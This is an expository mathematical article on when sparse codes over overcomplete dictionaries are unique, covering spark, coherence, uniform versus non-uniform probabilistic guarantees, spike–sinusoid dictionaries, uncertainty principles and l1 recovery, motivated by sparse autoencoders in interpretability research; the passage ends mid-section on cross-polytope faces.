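# Uniform and non-uniform guarantees for unique sparse decompositions

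## What a uniqueness theorem fixes and what it leaves to chance

A sparse decomposition writes a vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors taken from a larger collection. The collection is called a dictionary, its members are atoms, and the list of weights is a code. Engineers have long used such decompositions to compress and clean up sound and images. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, describe why the dictionary tends to grow large. Sinusoids capture steady tones with few numbers, and wavelets do the same for sharp edges. For a signal that mixes the two, an engineer joins both sets, which gives the dictionary twice as many atoms as the signal has dimensions. The same signal then has many codes. Anyone who interprets one of them needs a reason to think that no other code with few nonzero weights would support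 a different interpretation, and uniqueness theorems give such reasons under various conditions.

Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks, decompose activations in this way. An activation is the vector of numbers that a language model computes at some layer while it processes text. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that SAEs build directly on decades of work in sparse coding. An SAE is a small network with two halves, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual equations. The encoder turns an activation x in d dimensions into a code z = σ(Wx + b), where σ is a simple function that sets most entries to zero. The decoder computes Dz + b′, and training adjusts all the parameters until this output is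 close to x. The m columns of D are the atoms. If we subtract the constant b′, scale the atoms to length one, and assume for now that the reconstruction is exact, we get x = Dz, with at most k non-zero entries in z.

In practice m is much larger than d, so the matrix D has a kernel of at least m − d dimensions, made up of the vectors v with Dv = 0. If z is a code for x, so is z + tv for every number t, and every activation therefore has infinitely many codes. This is easy to overlook with an SAE because the encoder outputs exactly one code per activation. Another code that is just as sparse may still reproduce the activation equally well, and Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) stress in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this can happen even when the dictionary is fixed.

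### Spark and coherence

Sparsity can restore uniqueness because most of those infinitely many codes use many atoms. Whether it does depends on the spark of D, the smallest number of linearly dependent atoms. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) explains that the word combines "sparse" and "rank". Rank is the largest number of linearly independent columns, so the definitions look alike, but rank is quick to compute, while spark requires a search through subsets of columns.

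If k < spark/2, every k-sparse code is the unique sparsest code for its activation. The proof takes three lines:

1. Suppose z is k-sparse and a different code z′ gives the same activation, so that D(z − z′) = 0.
2. The difference z − z′ is a non-zero kernel vector, so it has at least spark(D) non-zero entries.
3. It has at most as many non-zero entries as z and z′ have together, so z′ uses at least spark(D) − k atoms, which is more than k.

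The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) also includes the converse, that the condition is necessary. If the spark is 2k or less, a smallest dependent set contains at most 2k atoms, and some weighted sum of them, with no weight equal to zero, is zero. Moving half the terms to the other side of the equation leaves at most k atoms on each side, which gives two different k-sparse codes for the same activation. Every k-sparse code is therefore unique if and only if spark > 2k, so no proof can extend this guarantee to values of k that violate the condition.

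The spark cannot exceed d + 1, since any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent. Dictionaries with random Gaussian entries reach this maximum with probability one. But computing the spark of a given dictionary is intractable in general. The coherence μ, which is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, is easier to compute. Bruckstein and colleagues prove that spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ, which gives uniqueness whenever k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

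Using coherence μ instead of spark gives a much weaker guarantee. With m atoms in d dimensions, μ is at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))). For 10,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions, this lower bound is about 0.03, so even for the best dictionary of that size, coherence can guarantee uniqueness only for decompositions with at most 17 atoms. A spark of 1,001 would guarantee it for up to 500.

### Four atoms in three dimensions

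A small example shows what happens when k reaches the threshold. The dictionary contains the three coordinate vectors e1, e2 and e3 and a fourth atom, (e1 + e2 + e3)/√3. The first three atoms sum to √3 times the fourth, so the vector (1, 1, 1, −√3) spans the kernel. None of its entries is zero, so no three atoms are dependent and the spark is 4. The theorem guarantees that one-atom codes are unique, but it does not cover two-atom codes because it requires k to be strictly less than spark/2, which is 2 here.

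It fails because the codes (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, √3) both give the activation (1, 1, 0). The second code subtracts e3 from √3 times the diagonal atom. The two codes have no atom in common, so an analyst who treated atoms as concepts would read the same activation in two unrelated ways.

Every code for the same activation as (2, 1, 0, 0) has the form (2 + t, 1 + t, t, −√3t). When t is not zero, the last two entries are non-zero, and the first two cannot both vanish, since one needs t = −2 and the other t = −1. Every rival therefore uses at least three atoms. The general code (a, b, 0, 0) has a two-atom rival only when a = b, which is a single line in the plane of possible values. For each of the other five pairs of atoms, codes also have two-atom rivals only on a single line. These lines arise because each pair of atoms spans a plane in three-dimensional space, and the planes of two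 disjoint pairs cross in a line. Activations on that line can be written with either pair.

*Spark-Level Sparsity and the ℓ1 Tail Minimization* (Lai, Li and Mondo, 2016) proves the general version. If the spark has its maximum value d + 1 and k lies strictly between d/2 and d, then on every support of size k, the code is the unique solution with k or fewer atoms except for a set of values with measure zero. A rival support of no larger size omits at least one atom of the original support, and by the spark condition that atom lies outside the span of the rival atoms. The values that the rival can reproduce therefore form a proper subspace. There are finitely many rivals, so the union of these subspaces has measure zero.

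This guarantee holds for generic values, so how far we can rely on it depends on where the values come from. Measured quantities with continuous noise almost never satisfy a = b. But if every active feature had the same strength, equal values, as in (1, 1, 0, 0), would be typical.

Uniqueness also depends on which rivals are permitted. Nelson and colleagues note that most SAEs restrict the non-zero entries of a code to be positive. This rules out the rival (0, 0, −1, √3). No two-atom code with positive entries has a two-atom rival with positive entries in this dictionary, because the difference of two such codes would have two positive and two negative entries, while every nonzero kernel vector has three entries of one sign and one of the other. With the positivity restriction, uniqueness therefore holds for all permitted values rather than almost all, with no change to D or k. This argument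 depends on the signs in this kernel and would fail with kernel (1, 1, −1, −1).

### Where the quantifier stands

Many theorems in this field also involve a random dictionary. They typically state that recovery succeeds "with high probability", which can mean at least three different things. Here, P_D is the probability over the draw of the dictionary, P_z is the probability over the draw of the code, and "success" is whatever the theorem is about, such as sparsest-code uniqueness.

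- Uniform: P_D(for all k-sparse z: success) ≥ 1 − ε.
- Fixed-vector: for all k-sparse z, P_D(success) ≥ 1 − ε.
- Random code, fixed dictionary: for the given D, P_z(success) ≥ 1 − ε.

Morgan and Nelson (2018), in *A note on reductions between compressed sensing guarantees*, write out the uniform and fixed-vector forms side by side, and the two differ only in where "for all" appears. Moving it can change the probability of success from 0 to 1. Suppose four atoms are drawn at random in three dimensions, with k = 2, and the goal is for the sparsest code to be unique. The kernel contains a vector v with all four entries non-zero, so (v1, v2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −v3, −v4) are equally sparse codes for the same signal. Every such dictionary therefore fails for some code, and the uniform probability is 0. But a code chosen before the draw, such as (2, 1, 0, 0), fails only if v1 = 2·v2, which has probability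 zero. The same reasoning applies to any other code chosen in advance, so the fixed-vector probability is 1. Both results hold because the codes that fail vary with the dictionary.

A uniform guarantee implies the fixed-vector one, since a dictionary that works for all codes works for any given code. A fixed-vector guarantee also implies a result about random codes. If a random dictionary fails on each fixed code with probability at most ε, and the code is drawn independently of the dictionary, then the probability of failure over both draws is at most ε. By Markov's inequality, all but a fraction √ε of dictionaries fail on at most a fraction √ε of codes. With ε = 0.0001, at least 99% of dictionaries work for at least 99% of codes. Neither implication holds in reverse. In particular, an analyst who knows that a dictionary works for 99% of codes still cannot tell from this whether it works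 for a particular code.

The fixed-vector form requires the vector to be independent of the dictionary. Computer scientists, who call the uniform form "for all" and the fixed-vector form "for each", often explain this requirement with an adversary. *Sublinear Time, Measurement-Optimal, Sparse Recovery For All* (2010) considers a sequence of signals measured by one matrix, where an adversary picks the second signal after seeing the reaction to the first. That reaction can leak information about the matrix, and with enough information the adversary can build a signal that defeats recovery. A "for all" guarantee still holds against such an adversary. Even without an adversary, a "for each" theorem no longer applies if the dictionary influences the vector or the vector influences the dictionary.

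The two traditions developed separately. According to *Combining geometry and combinatorics* (2008), geometric work produced the first uniform algorithms, while early combinatorial methods were correct on each signal of length n only with probability 1 − 1/n. Better proofs cannot always remove the difference between the two guarantees. Morgan and Nelson cite the requirement that the Euclidean error in the recovered code stay within a constant factor of the error of the best k-sparse approximation. Meeting it uniformly requires d to grow in proportion to m, while meeting it for a fixed vector requires only about k log m dimensions.

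### Support, signs and values

The term "random code" is ambiguous because three parts of a code can be random separately: which atoms it uses, the signs of the weights, and their sizes. Published guarantees differ in which of these parts they assume to be random.

| Guarantee | Dictionary | Support | Signs | Sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | one for all codes | any | any | any |
| Fixed-vector | random | chosen beforehand | chosen beforehand | chosen beforehand |
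| Typical-support | fixed | random | usually random | any |
| Generic-value | fixed | any | any | almost all |

The four-atom dictionary shows that randomness in the supports, the signs and the sizes is not interchangeable. Suppose one of the six pairs of atoms is picked at random and a fair coin sets each sign, but an adversary who sees the pair and not the signs chooses the sizes. Uniqueness then fails half the time. For e1 and e2, the adversary picks equal sizes, and another two-atom code gives the same signal whenever the signs agree. For e1 and the diagonal atom, the adversary picks sizes 1 and √3, and another such code exists whenever the signs differ. If the sizes instead come from a continuous distribution, uniqueness fails with probability zero, even if the adversary chooses both the pair and the signs. For this dictionary, the guarantee comes entirely from randomness in the sizes.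 Typical-support theorems rely on random supports and signs instead, which requires further conditions on D, including low coherence.

The word "nonuniform" is ambiguous because it names two of these statements. Ayaz and Rauhut (2018), in *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices*, use it for recovery of a given sparse vector with a random matrix, and warn that the small set of matrices that fail may depend on the vector. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, use it for recovery of "most" sparse vectors under one matrix, with the support drawn uniformly and the signs drawn independently. Their chapter switches between these senses without saying so. It ends an argument about a fixed vector and a Gaussian matrix by promising more detail on nonuniform guarantees, then holds the matrix fixed and randomises the vector. Both usages are legitimate negations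 of "uniform", so a reader who sees the word in an abstract still has to check whether the matrix or the vector was random.

### Three meanings of success

The statements above left "success" undefined, and theorems use it for three goals: the sparsest code is unique, ℓ1 minimisation finds it, and the answer stays approximately correct despite error. ℓ1 minimisation means choosing, among all codes for x, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. A computer can do this efficiently, whereas searching for the sparsest code is intractable in general. The goals are easy to confuse because the best-known theorems share a threshold. Bruckstein and colleagues show that k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 guarantees both that the sparsest code is unique and that ℓ1 minimisation returns it.

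Beyond that threshold, a code can be the unique sparsest one without being the ℓ1 solution, or the reverse. In the four-atom dictionary, the unique sparsest code for the activation (1, 1, −1) is (0, 0, −2, √3), whose absolute values sum to about 3.73. ℓ1 minimisation instead returns the three-atom code (1, 1, −1, 0), which has a sum of 3. The code (1, 1, 0, 0) is the only ℓ1 solution for its activation, with a sum of 2, although another code is equally sparse and has a sum of about 2.73.

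The failures also differ in extent. Whether ℓ1 minimisation recovers a real-valued code depends only on the code's support and signs, so if it fails for one code, it fails for every code with the same support and signs. On the pair formed by e3 and the diagonal atom, it fails whenever the two entries have opposite signs, which covers half the plane of possible entries, while sparsest-code uniqueness fails on one line. Lai and colleagues prove that some support always behaves this badly when k lies between d/2 and d.

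Bruckstein and colleagues drew a Gaussian dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. Its spark is 101, so every code with up to 50 atoms is the unique sparsest. Its coherence is 0.424, which guarantees that ℓ1 minimisation works only for one-atom codes. They generated 100 codes at each level of sparsity, with random supports and Gaussian values, and ℓ1 minimisation recovered them at every level up to 26 atoms. The figures of 50 and 1 are uniform guarantees, for uniqueness and ℓ1 minimisation respectively. The figure of 26 comes from estimating P_z(success) for one dictionary, and it leaves open whether some code with far fewer atoms would fail.

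An SAE reconstructs activations only approximately. Once a code may miss x by some distance δ, a neighbourhood of codes qualifies, so the theorems guarantee stability instead of uniqueness, meaning that any two acceptable sparse codes must be close together. For codes with k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, Bruckstein and colleagues bound the squared distance between such a code and the sparsest acceptable one by 4δ²/(1 − μ(2k − 1)). In the four-atom dictionary μ is 1/√3, so a one-atom code is at most about 3.1δ from the sparsest acceptable one. Their corresponding theorem for ℓ1 minimisation requires k < (1 + 1/μ)/4, which is 0.68 here, so it does not cover even one-atom codes. Other theorems on ℓ1 recovery assume the restricted isometry property, which means that D nearly preserves the length of every k-sparse code.

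Reconstruction error weakens generic-value guarantees the most, because a set of exceptions with measure zero gains positive measure once any tolerance is allowed. For example, the activation (a, b, 0, 0) lies at distance |a − b|/√2 from the plane spanned by e3 and the diagonal atom. If a and b are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that those two atoms give a second decomposition is zero with exact reconstruction, about 3% with a tolerance of 0.01, and about 26% with a tolerance of 0.1.

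## Spikes and sinusoids: one dictionary, three different answers

A recording of clicks over steady tones calls for two kinds of atom. In N dimensions, the spike e_t is 1 at time t and 0 at every other time, and the sinusoid f_ω has the value e^{2πiωt/N}/√N at time t. The N spikes and the N sinusoids each form an orthonormal basis, and together they give a dictionary with d = N and m = 2N. Every inner product between a spike and a sinusoid has absolute value 1/√N, so the coherence is 1/√N. Signals and weights are complex here, so a weight has a phase instead of a sign.

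The discrete Fourier transform f̂ of a signal f lists its weights in the sinusoid basis, so f equals both Σ f(t)e_t and Σ f̂(ω)f_ω. Subtracting one sum from the other gives a vector in the dictionary's kernel, with entries f(t) on the spikes and −f̂(ω) on the sinusoids, and every kernel vector has this form. Let supp f be the set of places where f is non-zero. The kernel vector then has |supp f| + |supp f̂| non-zero entries, and the spark is the smallest value of this sum over all non-zero signals. To find out when a sparse decomposition is unique, we therefore need to know how concentrated a signal and its transform can be at the same time.

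### The uncertainty principle and the Dirac comb

The discrete uncertainty principle, which Donoho and Stark published in 1989, limits that concentration: |supp f| · |supp f̂| ≥ N. Tao, in *An uncertainty principle for cyclic groups of prime order*, gives a proof that fits on one line:

max|f̂| ≤ Σ|f|/√N ≤ √(|supp f|/N) · ‖f‖ = √(|supp f|/N) · ‖f̂‖ ≤ √(|supp f| · |supp f̂|/N) · max|f̂|

The first step holds because every entry of a sinusoid has size 1/√N. The second follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the equality holds because the transform preserves length. Dividing by max|f̂| gives the bound on the product. Since two positive numbers with product at least N have a sum of at least 2√N, we also get |supp f| + |supp f̂| ≥ 2√N.

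The spark is therefore at least 2√N, and every code with fewer than √N atoms is the unique sparsest code for its signal. Coherence alone guarantees this only for codes with fewer than (1 + √N)/2 atoms, about half as many. The uncertainty principle gives a higher threshold because it uses the fact that spikes are orthogonal to one another, as are sinusoids.

The bound is sharp whenever N is a perfect square. The Dirac comb, which equals 1 at multiples of √N and 0 elsewhere, is its own Fourier transform, so it is both a sum of √N spikes and a sum of √N sinusoids. These two codes are equally sparse and share no atoms, so no uniform guarantee can extend to √N atoms for such N.

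### Sixteen dimensions, counted in full

For N = 16, the dictionary has 32 atoms and a spark of 8, so every 3-sparse code is unique. We can list every failure of uniqueness among 4-sparse codes.

If two different codes with at most four atoms each give the same signal, their difference is a kernel vector with at most eight non-zero entries. The numbers of spikes and sinusoids in this vector have a product of at least 16 and a sum of at most eight, so there must be four of each. *Discrete uncertainty principles and sparse signal processing* (Bandeira, Lewis and Mixon, 2015) restates a theorem of Donoho and Stark that identifies all such cases. Up to a scalar factor, the underlying signals are combs, possibly shifted in time, frequency or both. The spikes are at times a, a + 4, a + 8 and a + 12, and the sinusoids have frequencies b, b + 4, b + 8 and b + 12. With four choices of a and four of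 b, there are 16 dependent sets of eight atoms.

A four-atom support can have a rival only if it lies inside one of these 16 sets. Each set contains 70 groups of four atoms. Sets with the same a share their four spikes, and sets with the same b share their four sinusoids, so the four all-spike and four all-sinusoid groups appear in four sets each. The other 68 groups in each set appear in no other set. This gives 16 × 68 + 8 = 1,096 distinct groups, so about 3% of the 35,960 supports of size four are troublesome.

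Even on those supports, almost all choices of weights give a unique code. The exceptions form a single line on each of the 1,088 mixed supports and four lines on each of the other eight. For the spikes at times 0, 4, 8 and 12, the four lines are the multiples of (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, i, −1, −i), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −i, −1, i), one for each set of frequencies that can produce the same signals. In every exception, on any support, all four weights have the same absolute value, so any four-atom code with two weights of different absolute values is unique.

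A failure requires the four weights to have matching phases as well as equal sizes. If the weights have equal size but independent uniform phases, the phases match with probability zero. If fair coin flips instead set each weight on those four spikes to 1 or −1, four of the 16 sign patterns fail.

With more atoms, almost all values on a given support of independent atoms give a unique sparsest code exactly when no other atom lies in the support's span. If another atom lies in the span, it can replace one of the originals, and the new support reproduces every signal the old one could. If no other atom lies in the span, a rival support that is no larger and includes an outside atom can reproduce only the signals in a smaller subspace. To reproduce them all, its span would have to contain both the original span and the outside atom, which takes more dimensions than the rival has atoms.

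The dictionary has a spark of 8, so no atom lies in the span of six others, and on every support of up to six atoms uniqueness fails only for exceptional values. On some supports of seven atoms, it fails for every choice of values. Any seven atoms from one of the 16 comb sets span the eighth, which gives 16 × 8 = 128 such supports out of 3,365,856. A guarantee for seven atoms therefore has to exclude some supports as well as require continuous values.

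### Random supports and continuous values

Candès and Romberg, in *Quantitative Robust Uncertainty Principles and Optimally Sparse Decompositions*, use a probabilistic model to exclude them. Each spike enters the support independently with probability p_T, and each sinusoid with probability p_Ω, which gives a random set of times T and a random set of frequencies Ω. The weights on the chosen atoms are drawn independently from a continuous distribution with uniform phase.

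Under their Theorem 4.1, the code is the unique sparsest one with probability at least 1 − O(log N · N^−β), as long as the expected number of atoms is at most 0.266 · N/√((β + 1) log N). Here N is at least 512 and β is at least 1. A larger β raises the probability bound but lowers the limit on atoms. For N = 4,096 and β = 1, the limit is 267 expected atoms, whereas the uniform guarantee covers at most 63 atoms.

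The proof first shows that, with high probability over the random support, every signal supported on T has at most half its energy on the frequencies in Ω. A dependence among the chosen atoms would require a signal on T with all its energy on Ω, so the atoms are independent. To prove the energy bound, Candès and Romberg estimate the average size of a high power of a random matrix. The exponent grows like log N, which produces the logarithm in the theorem. This part of the proof does not use the weights.

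The second step is a deterministic dimension count. The dictionary restricted to any |T| spikes and |Ω| sinusoids has a kernel of dimension at most |T| · |Ω|/N. A nonzero kernel therefore requires |T| · |Ω| ≥ N, which is the uncertainty principle again. The bound on the dimension is less than half the number of atoms in the restriction, unless the restriction keeps the entire dictionary. If a rival support is no larger than the original and shares no atom with it, the signals that both can produce correspond to kernel vectors on the union of the two supports, so they form a space whose dimension is smaller than the size of the original support.

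The preprint's proof has a gap for rivals that share atoms with the original. It relies on the claim that two codes for the same signal agree on their shared atoms whenever the rival's atoms are independent. The comb at N = 16 is a counterexample. One set contains the spikes at 0, 4, 8 and 12 and the sinusoids at 0, 4 and 8. The other contains the same spikes and the sinusoids at 0, 4 and 12. Each set has seven independent atoms, and both span the same space. The signal f_8 has weight 0 on e_0 when written with the first set and weight 1 when written with the second.

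The theorem is still true, because the energy bound implies more than independence. If a spike outside T lay in the span of the support, some signal on T and that spike would have all its energy on Ω. This is impossible because signals on T can have at most half their energy on Ω, and adding one spike raises that maximum by at most |Ω|/N, which is far below a half. The same argument covers an extra sinusoid. Therefore no outside atom lies in the span, so by the rule from the previous subsection, every rival reproduces only a smaller subspace of signals.

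In the last step, the continuously distributed weights avoid these finitely many subspaces with probability one, as in the generic-value theorem of Lai and colleagues. Independent uniform phases would be enough here even if an adversary chose the weights' magnitudes, because a fixed linear equation among non-zero weights holds only for a set of phases with measure zero.

Candès and Romberg left open whether the factor √(log N) is necessary. *On the linear independence of spikes and sines* (Tropp, 2007) showed that it is unnecessary when both T and Ω are random. The energy bound then holds for supports up to a constant fraction of N, except with probability exp(−N^{1/2−ε}), and uniqueness for almost all values follows by the argument above. If the spikes are fixed first and only the sinusoids are random, constructions related to the comb make a logarithmic factor necessary. Combs also keep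 the failure probability from falling to exp(−N^{1/2+ε}), because there are only about exp(√N log N) ways to choose two sets with 2√N members in total, and at least one choice is a comb.

Shared atoms also matter in *The Sparsity Gap* (Tropp, 2010), which found that in incoherent dictionaries, other representations of a typical sparse signal need far more atoms than the original one, unless they reuse many of its atoms.

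### Random phases and ℓ1 minimisation

Candès and Romberg also ask when ℓ1 minimisation returns the sparsest code. Their Theorem 4.2 uses the same random model and allows an expected N/(8(β + 1) log N) atoms to leading order, again with failure probability O(log N · N^−β).

The proof constructs a dual certificate, a vector whose inner products equal the code's phases for atoms in the support and are smaller than 1 in absolute value for all other atoms. The random support makes the chosen atoms nearly orthogonal, so a natural candidate exists. The candidate's inner product with an atom outside the support is a weighted sum of the code's phases. Since the phases are independent of the support and average to zero, the terms mostly cancel, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the sum reaches 1 in absolute value. With order N/log N atoms in the support, that probability is at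 most 4N^−(β+1) for each outside atom, so the total over all 2N atoms is still small. The bound is too weak to keep the total small when the support has order N/√(log N) atoms, which explains the stricter condition.

This proof does not depend on the sizes of the weights, but in the comb example they affect whether the sparsest code is unique. A signal with N = 16 can have any four positive weights on the spikes at 0, 4, 8 and 12. Subtracting a small amount t from each of these weights and adding t to the weight of each sinusoid at 0, 4, 8 and 12 changes neither the signal nor the sum of absolute values, so ℓ1 minimisation has no unique answer, whatever the weights. The sparsest code is unique unless all four weights are equal.

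The phases may not need to be random. Candès and Romberg asked whether ℓ1 minimisation would succeed for all phases when the support is random, and pointed to work suggesting that it might, though with more logarithmic factors.

The theorem's constants are poor at moderate sizes. At N = 4,096 and β = 1, the leading term allows about 31 atoms, while an earlier bound by Elad and Bruckstein, which holds for every code, allows about 0.914√N, or 58. The random model also assumes at least 4(β + 1) log N expected spikes and as many expected sinusoids. If we treat the leading constant as exact, no support satisfies both conditions until N is around 27,000.

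In experiments, ℓ1 minimisation did far better. With N = 256, Candès and Romberg exactly recovered a signal made of 60 spikes and 60 sinusoids, although the uniform guarantee for the sparsest code covers only up to 15 atoms. They then ran 100 trials at each level of sparsity for N = 256, 512 and 1,024, with random supports and Gaussian weights, and recovery worked up to nearly N/2 atoms. The certificate used in their proof existed only up to about N/5 atoms, so the choice of certificate explains part of the gap between theorem and experiment. Like the Gaussian experiment of Bruckstein and colleagues, these trials cannot rule out rare failures.

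### A prime number of dimensions

The comb needs a regular spacing that divides N, and if N is prime, the only such spacings are the trivial ones, 1 and N. Tao proved that for prime N the uncertainty principle becomes |supp f| + |supp f̂| ≥ N + 1. The spark therefore has its maximum value, N + 1, and every code with fewer than N/2 atoms is unique, without any assumption of randomness.

Going from 16 dimensions to 17 raises the uniform guarantee from three atoms to eight. The difference is far bigger for larger N. The guarantee covers 63 atoms when N = 4,096 and 2,046 atoms when N is the prime 4,093. The coherence is nearly the same for these two dictionaries, so no bound based on coherence alone could account for the difference.

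Tao's proof relies on Chebotarëv's 1926 theorem that every square submatrix of the Fourier matrix is invertible when N is prime. If a non-zero f had |supp f| + |supp f̂| ≤ N, then f̂ would vanish at |supp f| or more frequencies. The square submatrix with |supp f| of these frequencies as rows and the times in supp f as columns would send a non-zero vector to zero, which contradicts invertibility. For composite N, singular square submatrices are easy to find. With N = 16, the entries for times 0 and 4 and frequencies 0 and 4 are all equal, so the transform of e_0 − e_4 vanishes at both frequencies.

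Beyond N/2, failures are more widespread in prime dimensions than in composite ones. Tao also proved that, conversely, any non-empty sets of times and frequencies with N + 1 members in total are the supports of some signal and its transform. Take a code with nine atoms when N = 17. Any nine of the other 25 atoms complete a dependent set of 18 and, for values along one line, give a rival code of the same size. Every support of size nine therefore has failing values, from 2,042,975 disjoint rivals. For N = 16, failures first appeared at four atoms but affected only 3% of supports. In both cases, the failing values have measure zero.

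Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004), in *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, found the same pattern in the related problem of recovering a signal made only of spikes from its transform on a set Ω of frequencies. When N is prime, these transform values determine every signal with at most |Ω|/2 spikes and almost every signal with fewer than |Ω| spikes.

### Exact uniqueness and near-ties

For composite N, the worst cases depend on exact cancellation, which changing N by one can remove. But signals that nearly have two sparse codes exist in every dimension. The standard example is a bell curve of suitable width, sampled at N points and wrapped around at the ends. Like the comb, it is its own Fourier transform. Bandeira and colleagues computed it for the prime N = 211, where only 99 of its entries exceed machine precision, about 2 × 10^−16. On a computer, the two supports therefore appear to have 198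 members in total, although Tao's theorem requires at least 212.

One code contains only those 99 spikes, and another contains only the corresponding 99 sinusoids. Each is the unique sparsest code for its signal because 99 is less than 211/2. But the two signals differ by less than 10^−15, so no measurement could distinguish them.

With a more realistic tolerance, the threshold falls back to the order of √N. Reproducing the bell curve to within 1% of its length takes about 2.2√N spikes, or the same number of sinusoids. For N = 4,093 that is 141 atoms, although exact decompositions are unique up to 2,046 atoms.

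Tao's theorem cannot exclude such cases because its proof shows that a determinant is non-zero without giving any information about its size. Tao does this by showing that a related whole number is not divisible by N. Candes and colleagues remarked that without a lower bound on the determinant's size, they could not see how to make the search for the sparsest code robust.

Later results show how small these determinants and the associated margins can be. Barnett (2020), in *How exponentially ill-conditioned are contiguous submatrices of the Fourier matrix?*, studied blocks of adjacent rows and columns. His bound implies that, when q + r ≤ N, some combination of q adjacent spikes matches a combination of r adjacent sinusoids with a relative error of exp(−πqr/(2N)), up to smaller factors. The exponent is proportional to qr/N, the quantity compared with 1 in the uncertainty principle. With his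 explicit constants, the error is below 10^−21 for N = 4,093 and 400 atoms of each kind.

Shah and Urschel (2026), in *On the exponential rate of the condition number of Fourier submatrices*, determined the exact exponential rate at which the condition number of square blocks grows. The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. For blocks of half the full size, it grows like 1.79^N. At N = 211 it exceeds 10^52, although the block is invertible.

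These near-ties involve clustered atoms, which are rare in random supports. The energy bound of Candès and Romberg ensures that the atoms in a typical support are far from linearly dependent, so if the support is known, a small error in the signal causes only a small error in the weights. But the last step of their uniqueness proof does not bound the distance from a random code to the nearest subspace where uniqueness fails, and the number of rival supports grows exponentially with N.

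For ℓ1 minimisation, Bandeira and colleagues proved that the limit of order √N applies even for prime N if recovery must be stable for every code. They also showed that the Fourier basis is unusual in this respect. If a random orthonormal basis replaces it, the joint dictionary with the spikes has the restricted isometry property with high probability for k up to a constant fraction of N (1/60,000 in their proof), which gives stable recovery of all k-sparse codes at once.

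## A Gaussian dictionary: every sparse vector or most of them

Joining the spikes to a random basis instead of the sinusoids gave stable recovery of every sparse code, and so does making all the atoms random. In the standard model, the entries of D are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/d, so each atom has length close to one. Mathematicians can quantify each kind of guarantee for this dictionary, and for the same pair of dimensions the numbers range from 89 atoms to 999.

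### The restricted isometry property

A dictionary has the restricted isometry property (RIP) at level s with constant δ if every s-sparse code z satisfies

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

If this holds at level 2k with any δ below 1, every k-sparse code is unique. Suppose z and z′ are k-sparse codes for the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and D maps it to zero. The left-hand inequality then gives (1 − δ)‖z − z′‖² ≤ 0, so the two codes are equal.

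The same inequality handles reconstruction error. If Dz and Dz′ both lie within ε of x, they lie within 2ε of each other, and therefore

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ).

For δ = 0.5 the codes can differ by at most 2.8ε, and for δ = 0.99 by at most 20ε. Spark alone gives no such bound. The Fourier dictionary in a prime number of dimensions has the largest possible spark, but its near-ties make δ almost 1 or larger.

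For two atoms of length one, δ is the absolute value of their inner product, so the best constant at level 2 is the coherence. In the four-atom dictionary, the coherence is 1/√3, or about 0.577, and the bound is 3.1ε, the same as from the coherence theorem.

ℓ1 minimisation needs a smaller constant. *Robust Recovery of Sparse Nonnegative Weights from Mixtures of Positive-Semidefinite Matrices* (2020) cites the condition δ < 1/√2 at level 2k, which ensures that ℓ1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse code stably. Since 0.577 is below 0.707, the condition covers one-atom codes in the four-atom dictionary, which the coherence theorem for stable ℓ1 recovery did not.

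### What it costs to cover every support

A Gaussian dictionary has the RIP at level 2k with high probability once d ≥ C k log(m/k), where C depends on the δ we want. The logarithm comes from the number of supports.

Take one set of 2k atoms. If d is at least some multiple of k, these atoms nearly preserve the length of every code on them, except with probability at most e^(−cd) for some constant c. A single draw of the dictionary has to succeed for all sets of 2k atoms at once, and there are at most (em/2k)^(2k) of them. Adding up the failure probabilities gives a total of at most

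exp(2k log(em/2k) − cd),

which is small only if d exceeds a multiple of k log(m/k). For a single support, d proportional to k would have been enough. With m = 2,000 and 2k = 100 there are about 10^171 supports, so the argument needs a failure probability below 10^−171 for each one.

This union bound is wasteful, because two supports that share 99 of their 100 atoms tend to fail together but the sum counts them separately. For d = 1,000 and m = 2,000, even with the most favourable scaling of D, the standard Gaussian tail bound guarantees ℓ1 recovery only for codes of up to four atoms. Stojnic (2013) also points out in *Lifting ℓ1-optimization strong and sectional thresholds* that the RIP is sufficient but not necessary for ℓ1 minimisation to work. Checking the RIP for a given dictionary is also intractable in general. To find the real limits, we need an exact description of when ℓ1 minimisation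 works.

### Counting codes as faces of a polytope

Suppose z has support S, and v is a non-zero vector in the kernel of D. For small positive t, moving from z to z + tv changes the sum of absolute values by

t · (Σ over S of sign(z_i)·v_i + Σ outside S of |v_i|).

The sum of absolute values is convex, so it is enough to check small steps away from z. The code z is the only ℓ1 solution exactly when the bracket is positive for every non-zero v in the kernel. The bracket depends on the support and signs of z but not on the sizes of its entries, so an adversary who controls only the sizes cannot affect whether z is the only solution.

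For success with every sign pattern on every support of size k, the condition becomes Σ over S of |v_i| < Σ outside S of |v_i|, for every S of size k and every non-zero v in the kernel. Bandeira and colleagues call this the null space property. It means that no non-zero kernel vector has half or more of its total absolute value on any k entries.

Only supports and signs matter, so there are finitely many cases, and we can count them geometrically. The codes whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a cross-polytope, which is an octahedron when m = 3. Each choice of k atoms and their signs corresponds to one face with k vertices, so there are 2^k · C(m, k) such faces, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms out of m. The dictionary maps the cross-polytope to a polytope in d dimensions, the convex hull of the atoms and their negatives. Some faces of the cross-polytope map to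 faces of this polytope, while others pass through its interior. When a face passes through the interior, some other code produces the same activation as a point on that face but has a smaller sum of absolute values, so ℓ1 minimisation misses that point.

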